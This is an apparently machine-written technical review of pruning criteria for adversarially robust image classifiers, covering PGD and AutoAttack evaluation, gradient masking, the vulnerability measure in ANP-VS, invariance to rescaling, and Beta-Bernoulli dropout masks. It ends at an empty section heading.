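# Pruning Criteria That Target Perturbation-Sensitive Features in Adversarially Robust Networks

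## Adversarial training, pruning, and the difference between a criterion and a penalty

Pruning removes weights, or whole units, from a neural network so that it takes less memory and runs faster. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep classifying correctly when someone slightly alters its inputs to fool it. Robust networks tend to be large, so since the late 2010s researchers have looked for ways to prune them without giving up the robustness. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, counted 26 such methods.

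Ordinary pruning removes the smallest weights. Some newer methods instead target the parts of a network that amplify input perturbations, since the network may be more robust without them. Adversarial Neural Pruning with Vulnerability Suppression (ANP-VS, 2020) learns which units to switch off by training on attacked inputs. Pruning without Adversarial examples (PwoA, 2022) prunes an already robust network using only clean inputs. Some papers report that the pruned network is more robust than the original, while others report only that it keeps most of the original's robustness.

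### Attacks and the measurement of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person would normally still classify it correctly, but the network does not. A perturbation budget limits the size of the change. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the usual budget is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change all of them, each by at most 8/255. The change $\delta$ must therefore satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$.

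Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, measured an ordinary network at 95.01% accuracy on unperturbed test images (clean accuracy) and 0.00% on attacked versions of the same images (robust accuracy).

The standard way to find a damaging change is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at a random point inside the budget, computes how the loss (the error measure that training tries to make small) responds to each colour value, and moves every value a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. Any value that has gone over the budget comes back to the edge of it. Then the attacker does the same again from the new point:

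$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the perturbation budget.

A robust accuracy figure means little without details of the attack used to measure it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a single CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

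Running PGD for more steps does not always help, because the attack depends on gradients. If the gradients are uninformative, PGD finds no adversarial examples and the network looks robust, even though such examples exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) traces it to causes such as non-differentiable operations, numerical instability and randomness in the defence, and notes that it can be unintentional. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), it is one of the most common reasons why a defence seems to work and later breaks.

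*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a simple case in which PGD fails. If a network assigns the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem and divided its output scores by a constant. This left the model's predictions unchanged but restored the gradients, and PGD started to work.

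To make robustness evaluation more reliable, Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

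A penalty that flattens a network's internal activations could plausibly mask gradients by accident, so a gain measured with PGD alone is weaker evidence than the same gain under AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy. The robust accuracies in the 40s that are common in pruning work come from much smaller networks.

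### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training means training on attacked inputs, generated afresh as the network changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, but experiments support using it. The group restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. A much worse perturbation could still exist, but the result suggests that gradient methods would struggle to find one.

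Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to the inner loop. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary weight update. Training with $K$ attack steps per update therefore takes roughly $K+1$ times as much compute as ordinary training. This formula is only approximate. Shafahi and colleagues compared 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 5,418 minutes for seven-step adversarial training, a factor of about seven where the formula predicts eight. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the factor at nine for the ten-step recipe now common, where it predicts eleven. The steps cannot run in parallel on extra machines because, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*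 (2026) points out, each step needs the perturbation that the previous one produced.

Shafahi and colleagues reduced the compute needed for adversarial training by taking the gradients for the weights and the image from the same backward pass. Their "free" variant trains on each batch several times in a row, updating the weights and perturbation together, and makes proportionally fewer passes over the data. With eight repeats, it took 785 minutes and reached 46.82% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for the seven-step network, though its clean accuracy was about 1.3 points lower. The compute that a pruning method saves by avoiding adversarial examples therefore depends heavily on which kind of adversarial training it replaces.

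### Why robust networks are large

A robust classifier usually needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary one, because it must separate the whole box of permitted perturbations around each point from the boxes of other classes, rather than just separating the points. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn the ordinary task collapsed under PGD training and predicted the same class for everything. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls PGD training useless for low-capacity models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights to work out how robustness grows with size.

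Larger networks are not always more robust. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which shrinking the last stage of a network improved its robustness. It also describes growing a network in stages during adversarial training. The final network had 21.4% fewer weights than a standard ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image classifier) and used nearly the same number of operations. Its accuracy against 20-step PGD was 56.94%, compared with 51.70% for the standard network. The training recipe also smooths training in other ways, so the growth may not account for the whole improvement.

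Pruning relies on a related assumption, that a network needs many weights to find a good solution but fewer to represent it. This assumption has often held for clean accuracy. Piras and colleagues explain that it is riskier for robust accuracy, because the pruned network must preserve the complicated decision boundary without some of the weights that formed it.

### What pruning removes and what it saves

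A mask is a vector with one entry per weight or unit, where 1 keeps it and 0 switches it off. Some methods allow values in between during training. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, and the pruning rate is the original size divided by the remaining size, so 75% sparsity is a pruning rate of 4x and 99% is 100x. The ideal mask would have the lowest loss of all masks that keep a given number of weights, but there are far too many to check, so in practice every method uses a shortcut.

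Magnitude pruning, the oldest common shortcut, removes the weights closest to zero on the assumption that they matter least. Fine-tuning usually follows, training the remaining weights further to recover the lost accuracy. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) applied this basic routine to a small network trained adversarially on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They set between 20% and 80% of the weights to zero, choosing those smallest in magnitude, and retrained the network. Clean accuracy stayed at about 98.3% throughout, while accuracy against PGD with a budget of 0.3 fell from 91.17% without pruning to 89.59% with 80% of the weights removed.

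MNIST is an easy task, so such a mild loss is weak evidence about CIFAR-10. In the wider literature that Dangarikar and Merkel review, some studies find that heavy magnitude pruning damages robustness, while others find that pruning improves it even without adversarial training. The studies differ in what they prune, when they prune and how they train, any of which might explain the disagreement.

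Unstructured pruning removes individual weights and leaves zeros scattered through the network. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or convolutional channels (a channel is one filter's output across the image). Unstructured pruning can remove any weight, so it generally keeps more accuracy at the same sparsity, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros. Structured pruning leaves a smaller network that any machine can run faster. For instance, halving the channels throughout a convolutional network halves both the inputs and the outputs of most layers, which reduces weights and operations to about a quarter.

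These savings apply to inference (running the trained network), which requires memory for the weights and operations for each input. Adversarial training takes several times more compute than standard training but doesn't change the compute needed for inference if the architecture stays the same. Pruning reduces the resources needed for inference. The largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained would take up about 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, and 4x pruning would reduce that to roughly 0.3 gigabytes, or somewhat more for unstructured pruning, which also has to store the positions of the remaining weights. But the usual procedure trains the large network adversarially and then fine-tunes the pruned one, so producing the small network takes more compute than training the large one alone.

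ANP-VS keeps the inner attack loop, so it still needs the compute of adversarial training. PwoA drops the loop during pruning, but it starts from a robust network that someone must already have trained. Better-planned training is an alternative to pruning. Bartoldson and colleagues balanced network size against the amount of data and, without pruning, beat the previous best result by about a point under AutoAttack, using a network a third the size and the same training budget.

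### Features that amplify perturbations

The idea that some parts of a network should be removed draws heavily on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which defines a feature as any function $f$ that maps an input to a number. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}(y \cdot f(x))$ is above zero. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Non-robust features help with clean accuracy, so ordinary training does not discourage their use.

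"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which each training image was perturbed slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it still did well on the original test images, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes. In a second experiment, the training set was rebuilt to keep only the features that a robust network used, and ordinary training on the result produced some robustness.

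How far this holds is disputed. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the second experiment and got 2.0% robust accuracy at the 8/255 budget, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt data. They also argue that some adversarial examples exploit no feature of the data, only blind spots of a particular trained network, which they call adversarial bugs. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed that other causes might exist.

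Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019) applied the idea to hidden layers instead of the input in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, which introduced ANP-VS. A latent feature is the output of one unit in a hidden layer. They hypothesized that some latent features amplify a small input perturbation while others barely change, and that the resulting buildup of distortion is the main cause of wrong predictions. If so, pruning the amplifying units should make a network both smaller and more robust.

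Non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues are patterns in the data, and a single unit need not carry a single pattern. These features are also useful by definition, so removing them should reduce clean accuracy. If the blind spots that Crawford and colleagues describe are located in identifiable units, they would be better targets for pruning, because the network would lose nothing without them.

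### Criterion and penalty

A method can act on amplifying units through its pruning criterion or through a training penalty. A pruning criterion is the rule that decides which weights or units to remove. A training penalty is a term added to the loss that reshapes the weights but removes nothing by itself. The two are easy to confuse because a penalty can change which weights the criterion selects. For example, given two weights of size 0.5 and 0.3, magnitude pruning would remove the 0.3 weight. If a sensitivity penalty first shrinks the 0.5 weight to 0.1, magnitude pruning removes that one instead, but the criterion still depends only on weight size.

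Several methods in the survey by Piras and colleagues push the network towards sparsity and then remove the smallest weights. One does this by penalising the absolute size of the weights during adversarial training. Others, including PwoA, apply an optimisation procedure to a robust network. ANP-VS has both a criterion and a penalty, and its equations keep them separate. It trains a mask on the loss under attack and applies a distortion penalty to the weights.

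The distinction between a criterion and a penalty matters when interpreting experiments. A penalty may improve robustness even without pruning, in which case the improvement is not due to the pruning criterion. To show that a sensitivity-based criterion works, an experiment has to keep the training and the penalty fixed, replace the criterion with plain magnitude pruning at the same pruning rate, and test whether robust accuracy drops.

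## Measuring how much a feature amplifies a perturbation

A criterion that removes perturbation-sensitive units needs a sensitivity score for each unit. Madaan and colleagues use the average distance a unit's output moves when an attacker perturbs the input, and call it the unit's vulnerability. This score is simple to compute, but it depends on the scale of the unit's output, and in the ANP-VS experiments it poorly predicts which networks are robust.

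### From one unit to the whole network

Let $z_{lk}$ be the output of unit $k$ in layer $l$ for a clean image, and $\tilde{z}_{lk}$ its output for the attacked version of the same image. The vulnerability of the unit is the expected absolute difference over the data:

$$v_{lk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\left|z_{lk} - \tilde{z}_{lk}\right|$$

The vulnerability of a network with $L$ layers is the average over the $N_l$ units in each layer, and then over the hidden layers that come before the logits (the scores from which the network picks a class):

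$$V = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-2}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l} v_{lk}$$

Every layer has equal weight in this average, so a unit in a 64-unit layer counts eight times as much as a unit in a 512-unit layer.

Computing the score requires running PGD on each image and recording every unit's output on the clean and attacked versions. The CIFAR-10 evaluation in *ANP VS*, the code of Madaan, Shin and Hwang, uses 40 PGD steps of size 0.007 and a budget of 0.03, slightly under 8/255. For the 10,000 test images, that comes to 400,000 forward and backward passes. Adversarial training with 10 attack steps per image for 200 passes over the 50,000 training images takes about 100 million such passes, so measuring vulnerability once adds almost no compute.

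A feature's measured amplification depends on the attack. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) measured the relative error between clean and perturbed layer outputs, and in every experiment PGD produced a much higher error than FGSM, a one-step attack. The perturbation that raises the loss may not be the one that changes a particular unit most, so a unit can score low even if it is sensitive to other perturbations. Gradient masking can also make many units look more stable than they are.

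Vulnerability measures distortion, which is slightly different from amplification. A late unit can be heavily distorted just because an earlier layer amplified the perturbation. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared clean and attacked images layer by layer in 12 combinations of dataset and model, and the largest single jump between layers often accounted for most of the total amplification. Averaging over layers hides such a jump, and a criterion that removes the most distorted units may remove units downstream of the layer that amplified the perturbation.

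### Two units and a change of scale

Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the attacker adds (0.1, −0.1), which makes it (1.1, 0.9). Two units receive this input and apply the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

Suppose an attack changes the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9). Unit A has weights (2, −2) and a bias of 0.5, so its output goes from 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5 to 2.2 − 1.8 + 0.5 = 0.9. Unit B has weights (1, 0) and no bias, so its output goes from 1 to 1.1. To remove one unit, magnitude pruning picks B, because its absolute weights add up to 1 and A's add up to 4. Vulnerability pruning picks A, because the attack changed its output by 0.4 and B's by 0.1.

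Dividing A's incoming weights and bias by 8 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 8 does not change the function the network computes. A's output becomes 8 times smaller, but the next layer multiplies it by weights that are 8 times larger.

| | Incoming weights | Sum of absolute weights | Clean output | Attacked output | Distortion | Relative distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | (2, −2) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 80% |
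| Unit B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Unit A, rescaled | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 | 0.05 | 80% |

Magnitude pruning now drops A instead of B, and vulnerability pruning drops B instead of A. The network's behaviour has not changed on either clean or attacked inputs.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested whether pruning criteria keep the same units when the units are rescaled. The experiment multiplied the units in one layer of a small CIFAR-10 network by random factors between 0.01 and 100, adjusted the outgoing weights to keep the network's output the same, and compared the half of the units that each criterion kept before and after. The overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) was 0.359 for weight magnitude and 0.346 for the variance of a unit's activations. Random selection gives about 0.333, so both criteria were close to useless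 as descriptions of what the network does. A third score, which multiplies the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights, kept exactly the same units every time.

Asiaee did not test vulnerability, but vulnerability grows in proportion to a unit's scale, as the standard deviation does, so it should fail the same way. Factors from 0.01 to 100 are extreme. Ordinary training probably doesn't produce such differences between units, and weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, discourages them. If A has one outgoing weight of 1, its squared weights (leaving out the bias) sum to 9 before the rescaling and about 64 after it, so the original version has the smaller penalty. But the scale that minimises the penalty depends on the sizes of the weights, which have no necessary connection with robustness.

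Relative distortion avoids the problem because A moves by 80% of its clean value at either scale, and B by 10%. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), which perturbs hidden layers directly during training, also experiments with a normalised distance because each neuron may have its own distribution of activations. However, relative distortion is undefined when a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero on a clean image, which happens often. Dividing the average distortion by the average activation would fix this for any unit that is sometimes active, but would give high scores to units that are rarely active and may hardly matter.

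The other remedy is to multiply each unit's distortion by the size of its outgoing weights, as Asiaee's third score does with variance. If unit A's outgoing weight is 1 before the rescaling and 8 after it, its score is 0.4 both times (0.4 × 1 and 0.05 × 8). *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) builds invariance to rescaling into a pruning criterion for individual weights.

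### What batch normalisation changes

Many image classifiers, including the VGG-16 network (a standard 16-layer design) in *Adversarial Neural Pruning* (2019), the first version of the ANP-VS paper, apply batch normalisation before each ReLU. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a unit's input signal $u$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

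$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right)$$

Dividing the incoming weights by 8 also divides $u$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by 8, so the output stays the same and the outgoing weights need no adjustment. This case favours vulnerability over magnitude, because the vulnerability ranking stays the same while magnitude pruning may change its choice, since it depends on a weight scale that no longer affects the output.

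Batch normalisation still allows the rescaling from the example. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* that scaling $\gamma$ down and the next layer's weights up by the same factor leaves that layer's output unchanged. (For a ReLU unit, $\beta$ has to shrink along with $\gamma$.) This flips the vulnerability ranking, as before. They still consider $\gamma$ a better basis for comparing channels than the raw weights, because it always multiplies a normalised signal. In practice, batch normalisation probably makes distortions more comparable between units, but it doesn't guarantee this.

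Comparisons between whole networks are harder to correct. If the next layer also has batch normalisation, dividing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 8 for every unit in a layer does not affect the network's output, because the next normalisation cancels the difference. The ranking of units within the layer stays the same, but the layer's average vulnerability is 8 times lower. Two equally robust networks can therefore have very different values of $V$.

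### Worst-case change and the size of the weights

Vulnerability and weight magnitude are closely related, at least in the first layer. Before the activation function, a perturbation $\delta$ changes a unit's output by $w \cdot \delta$, the sum of the terms $w_i \delta_i$. With a budget of $\epsilon$ per input value, no term can exceed $\epsilon |w_i|$. The attacker reaches this limit on all terms at once by giving each $\delta_i$ the sign of $w_i$, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed for linear models. The largest possible change is therefore the budget times the L1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values:

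$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} |w \cdot \delta| = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

With a budget of 0.1, unit A can change by at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and unit B by at most 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The distortions in the example reach these limits because the perturbation (0.1, −0.1) is a worst case for both units. ReLU can reduce the change but never increase it.

*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) proposed removing the convolutional filters with the smallest L1 norm. For linear units in the first layer, this keeps the ones whose output an attacker can change most, so a criterion that removes the units with the largest worst-case distortion would prune them in the opposite order. On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, removing the smallest filters worked better than removing random ones or the largest ones. That result is about clean accuracy, but it suggests a conflict, because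 the units that react most to an attack may also react most to the image.

The opposition between magnitude pruning and vulnerability pruning weakens for two reasons. First, a real attack applies one perturbation to all units, and it can't be the worst case for each of them. A third unit with weights (1, 1) would not move at all under (0.1, −0.1), although another perturbation within the budget could move it by 0.2. Second, units in deeper layers receive features that move by different amounts. A weight of 10 on a feature that moves by 0.01 produces a change of 0.1, while a weight of 1 on a feature that moves by 0.5 produces a change of 0.5. Both criteria would then drop the unit with the weight of 1.

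### Does low vulnerability go with high robust accuracy?

Madaan and colleagues report both vulnerability and accuracy for eight networks on CIFAR-10, which allows a test of the measure. The robust accuracies are against PGD attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.76% | 13.79% | 0.077 |
| Bayesian pruning, no adversarial training | 92.91% | 14.30% | 0.037 |
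| Adversarial training | 87.50% | 49.85% | 0.050 |
| Adversarial training after pretraining | 87.50% | 52.25% | 0.041 |
| TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 80.33% | 52.08% | 0.045 |
| Adversarial training with ADMM pruning | 78.15% | 47.37% | 0.034 |
| Adversarially trained Bayesian network | 86.69% | 51.87% | 0.267 |
| ANP-VS | 88.18% | 56.21% | 0.019 |

ANP-VS has the lowest vulnerability and the highest robust accuracy, as intended. In the rest of the table, lower vulnerability does not go with higher robust accuracy. Bayesian pruning without adversarial training has lower vulnerability than adversarial training (0.037 against 0.050) but much lower robust accuracy (14.30% against 49.85%). The adversarially trained Bayesian network is more than five times as vulnerable as the ordinary adversarially trained one, yet slightly more robust.

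Across all eight networks, the Spearman correlation between low vulnerability and high robust accuracy is 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without ANP-VS, which was trained to have low vulnerability, the correlation is −0.04. Eight networks are too few for a precise estimate, but the table gives little reason to treat $V$ as a general measure of robustness.

Vulnerability tracks robust accuracy better among similar networks. Across the three unpruned, non-Bayesian networks with some form of adversarial training, vulnerability falls from 0.050 to 0.045 to 0.041 as robust accuracy rises from 49.85% to 52.08% to 52.25%. The same pattern holds for these three on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, but not on MNIST. There, the pretrained network has a vulnerability of 0.412, against 0.045 for plain adversarial training, although the two are almost equally robust. An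 MNIST network with standard training has a vulnerability of only 0.129 and a robust accuracy of zero.

Part of the mismatch probably comes from how $V$ is averaged. A pruned unit outputs zero for both the clean and the attacked image, so its distortion is zero. If pruned units still count in the average, any pruning lowers $V$, whether or not the removed units were sensitive. This effect could be large for the network with Bayesian pruning, which takes up only 12.41% of the original memory. ANP-VS is about as sparse (76.53% against 75.92%) but has about half the vulnerability, so pruning alone can't explain its low $V$.

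All the weights in the Bayesian network of *Adv-BNN* (2018) are random, so a unit's output can vary between two runs on the same image. If the clean and attacked runs drew different weights, some of the 0.267 is noise unrelated to the attack. The network's robust accuracy of 51.87% is also uncertain. *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) attacked this type of network with a version of PGD better suited to random weights and tuned the baseline, ordinary adversarial training. The Bayesian network was then not significantly more robust than the baseline. But even if 51.87% is a few points too high, there is no difference in robustness comparable to the fivefold difference in vulnerability.

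The attack may be weak in places. It left an ordinary network with 13.79% robust accuracy, whereas Shafahi and colleagues measured 0.00% with a similar attack at nearly the same budget. The vulnerability figures presumably come from the same attacked images, so a weak attack would affect them too.

Other ways of comparing clean and attacked features agree better with robustness. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that does not depend on the overall scale of the activations. It found that clean and attacked representations were substantially similar in adversarially trained networks and very different in standard ones. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) measured how much an attack changes the similarities between images in a hidden layer, batch by batch.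 In three kinds of adversarially trained network, this change had a correlation of between 0.37 and 0.49 with the resulting loss of accuracy, so it accounts for at most a quarter of the variation in that loss.

### Why distortion need not reach the output

A distorted feature matters only if the distortion changes the class the network predicts, and several things can prevent this. If two units feed the next layer through weights of 1 and −1 and both rise by 0.4, the changes cancel. If a signal rises from −3 to −2 before a ReLU, the output is zero in both cases. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. For this reason, *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026), which studies how small numerical errors grow inside networks, measures amplification only in the directions that affect the prediction.

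To change the predicted class, the perturbation that remains at the logits has to overcome the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the next. If the margin is more than $2e$ and no logit moves by more than $e$, the class can't change. Asiaee uses this argument to bound how often a pruned network disagrees with the original. The argument also applies to attacks, so a network with large distortions and large margins can be more robust than one with small distortions and tiny margins.

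For units that feed directly into the logits, Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, work out how far one unit must move to change the class. With correct class $y$ and rival class $\hat{y}$, logits $l$, and weights $W$ from unit $i$ to the two logits, the required change is:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{l_y - l_{\hat{y}}}{W_{i,\hat{y}} - W_{i,y}}$$

Suppose unit A from the example feeds the logits with a weight of 0.5 to the correct class and 1.5 to the rival, and the correct class is ahead by 2. A would have to rise by 2 / (1.5 − 0.5) = 2 to erase that lead, so its rise of 0.4 removes a fifth of the margin. After the rescaling, the weights are 4 and 12, the required rise is 0.25, and the actual rise of 0.05 is still a fifth of it. If the correct class were ahead by only 0.3, the same distortion would change the prediction.

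Dividing distortion by the required change thus gives a score that does not depend on scale and accounts for the output. The calculation is this simple only for the last hidden layer. Suri and Evans also warn against using the required change directly as a training loss, because the network tends to satisfy it by inflating its logits or shrinking its weights. A penalty on absolute distortion has a similar problem, because a unit can shrink its output while the next layer enlarges its weights.

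Latent distortion can still be harmful. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) directly perturbed the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks and found them highly susceptible to small changes. Fine-tuning the networks against such changes improved their robust accuracy under PGD. This supports the idea of Madaan and colleagues that reducing distortion inside the network helps, but Kumari, Singh and colleagues retrained the weights and did not remove any units.

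Removing sensitive units can lower both accuracy and robustness. Suri and Evans hoped this would make networks more robust, but found no amount of pruning that did so while keeping any useful accuracy. Cutting the 20% of last-layer features with the smallest required change lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3. Cutting nearly half of the features, starting with those with the largest required change, made almost no difference. Their score measures a unit's influence on the output but not how far an attack moves the unit, so this is not a direct test of vulnerability pruning. But the result suggests the same conflict as the L1 norm, which is that a unit that can easily change the answer is often one the network relies on.

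## Bayesian pruning masks trained on adversarial examples

ANP-VS mostly avoids this conflict because it never ranks units by vulnerability. Madaan and colleagues give each unit a probability of staying on, train these probabilities on attacked images, and remove the units whose probability falls close to zero. A unit that an attack distorts heavily can stay if it helps the network classify attacked images. ANP-VS uses vulnerability only in a training penalty on the weights, which accounts for little of its robustness gain.

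### A mask with learned probabilities

The mask in ANP-VS comes from *Adaptive Network Sparsification with Dependent Variational Beta-Bernoulli Dropout* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which aimed to shrink ordinary networks and did not consider attacks. The mask builds on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off so that the network does not depend on any single one. Ordinary dropout uses one preset probability, such as 0.5, for every unit in a layer. Lee and colleagues learn a separate probability for each unit and delete the units that end up almost always off.

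Let $\pi_k$ be the probability that unit $k$ is on, and let $z_k$ be its entry in the mask. The method is Bayesian, so it treats $\pi_k$ as uncertain and starts from a prior, a distribution over the values that $\pi_k$ might have before training sees any data:

$$\pi_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha/K,\,1), \qquad z_k \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi_k)$$

$K$ is the number of units in the layer and $\alpha$ controls how sparse the layer is. The second expression means that $z_k$ is 1 with probability $\pi_k$ and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues set $\alpha/K$ to 0.0001, which makes the prior mean of $\pi_k$ about 0.0001. Almost every unit is therefore expected to be off under the prior, unless the data provide evidence for keeping it on.

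Bayesian methods combine the prior with the data to get a posterior, the distribution over $\pi_k$ after training. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so Lee and colleagues approximate it with a Kumaraswamy distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, $a_k$ and $b_k$, for each unit:

$$q(\pi_k) = a_k b_k\, \pi_k^{a_k-1}\left(1-\pi_k^{a_k}\right)^{b_k-1}$$

This distribution closely resembles the beta distribution but is easier to sample. To draw a value of $\pi_k$, the computer picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

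$$\pi_k = \left(1-u^{1/b_k}\right)^{1/a_k}$$

A small change in $a_k$ or $b_k$ changes the result smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust both numbers. The network then has to turn $\pi_k$ into a mask entry. An entry that jumps between exactly 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so during training Lee and colleagues use a relaxed version that can also take values in between:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{1+r^{1/\tau}}, \qquad r = \frac{(1-\pi_k)(1-u')}{\pi_k\,u'}$$

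Here $u'$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.1. Lowering the temperature moves the entries closer to 0 or 1.

Suppose a unit has $a_k = 2$ and $b_k = 1$, and the first random number is 0.19. Then $\pi_k = \sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. If the second random number is 0.5, the mask entry is almost exactly 1 and the unit works normally. If it is 0.05, the entry is about 0.0006 and the unit is practically off. Only second numbers very close to 0.1 give an intermediate entry, so when $\pi_k = 0.9$ the unit is on in about 90% of draws.

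The mask adds very little to the size of the network during training. A VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, so two numbers per channel add 8,448 values to about 14.7 million weights.

### The cost of keeping a unit

Training balances how well the network classifies images against how far the posterior strays from the prior. Lee and colleagues measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For this prior and posterior it has an exact formula. With $c$ short for $\alpha/K$, the cost of unit $k$ is:

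$$D_k = \log\frac{a_k b_k}{c} - \left(1-\frac{1}{b_k}\right) - \left(1-\frac{c}{a_k}\right)\left(\gamma+\Psi(b_k)+\frac{1}{b_k}\right)$$

The KL divergence for a layer, $D_{KL}$, is the sum of these costs over its units. $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and $\Psi$ is the digamma function, a standard function that most numerical software includes. With $b_k = 1$, the average keep probability is $a_k/(a_k+1)$, and the cost simplifies to $\log(a_k/c) + c/a_k - 1$. For $c = 0.0001$ this gives:

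| Average probability of being on | KL cost of the unit |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 (the prior) | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 10.4 |
| 0.99 | 12.8 |

A unit is worth keeping at a probability of 0.9 if it improves the log-likelihood, summed over the whole training set, by more than 10.4, or about 0.0002 per image on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Without scaling, the KL term therefore removes only units that contribute almost nothing. Lee and colleagues multiply it by up to 8 to prune harder. The commands that Madaan and colleagues published with their code set "beta weight", a parameter that seems to play the same role, to 2 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for MNIST.

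The penalty on a unit does not depend on how much compute the unit uses, although a channel in an early layer of a convolutional network processes a much larger image than one in a late layer. Lee and colleagues also found that the penalty was too weak for the first two layers of a small MNIST network, which have few filters, so they multiplied it by a further 20 in the first layer and 8 in the second.

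### Putting attacked images into the objective

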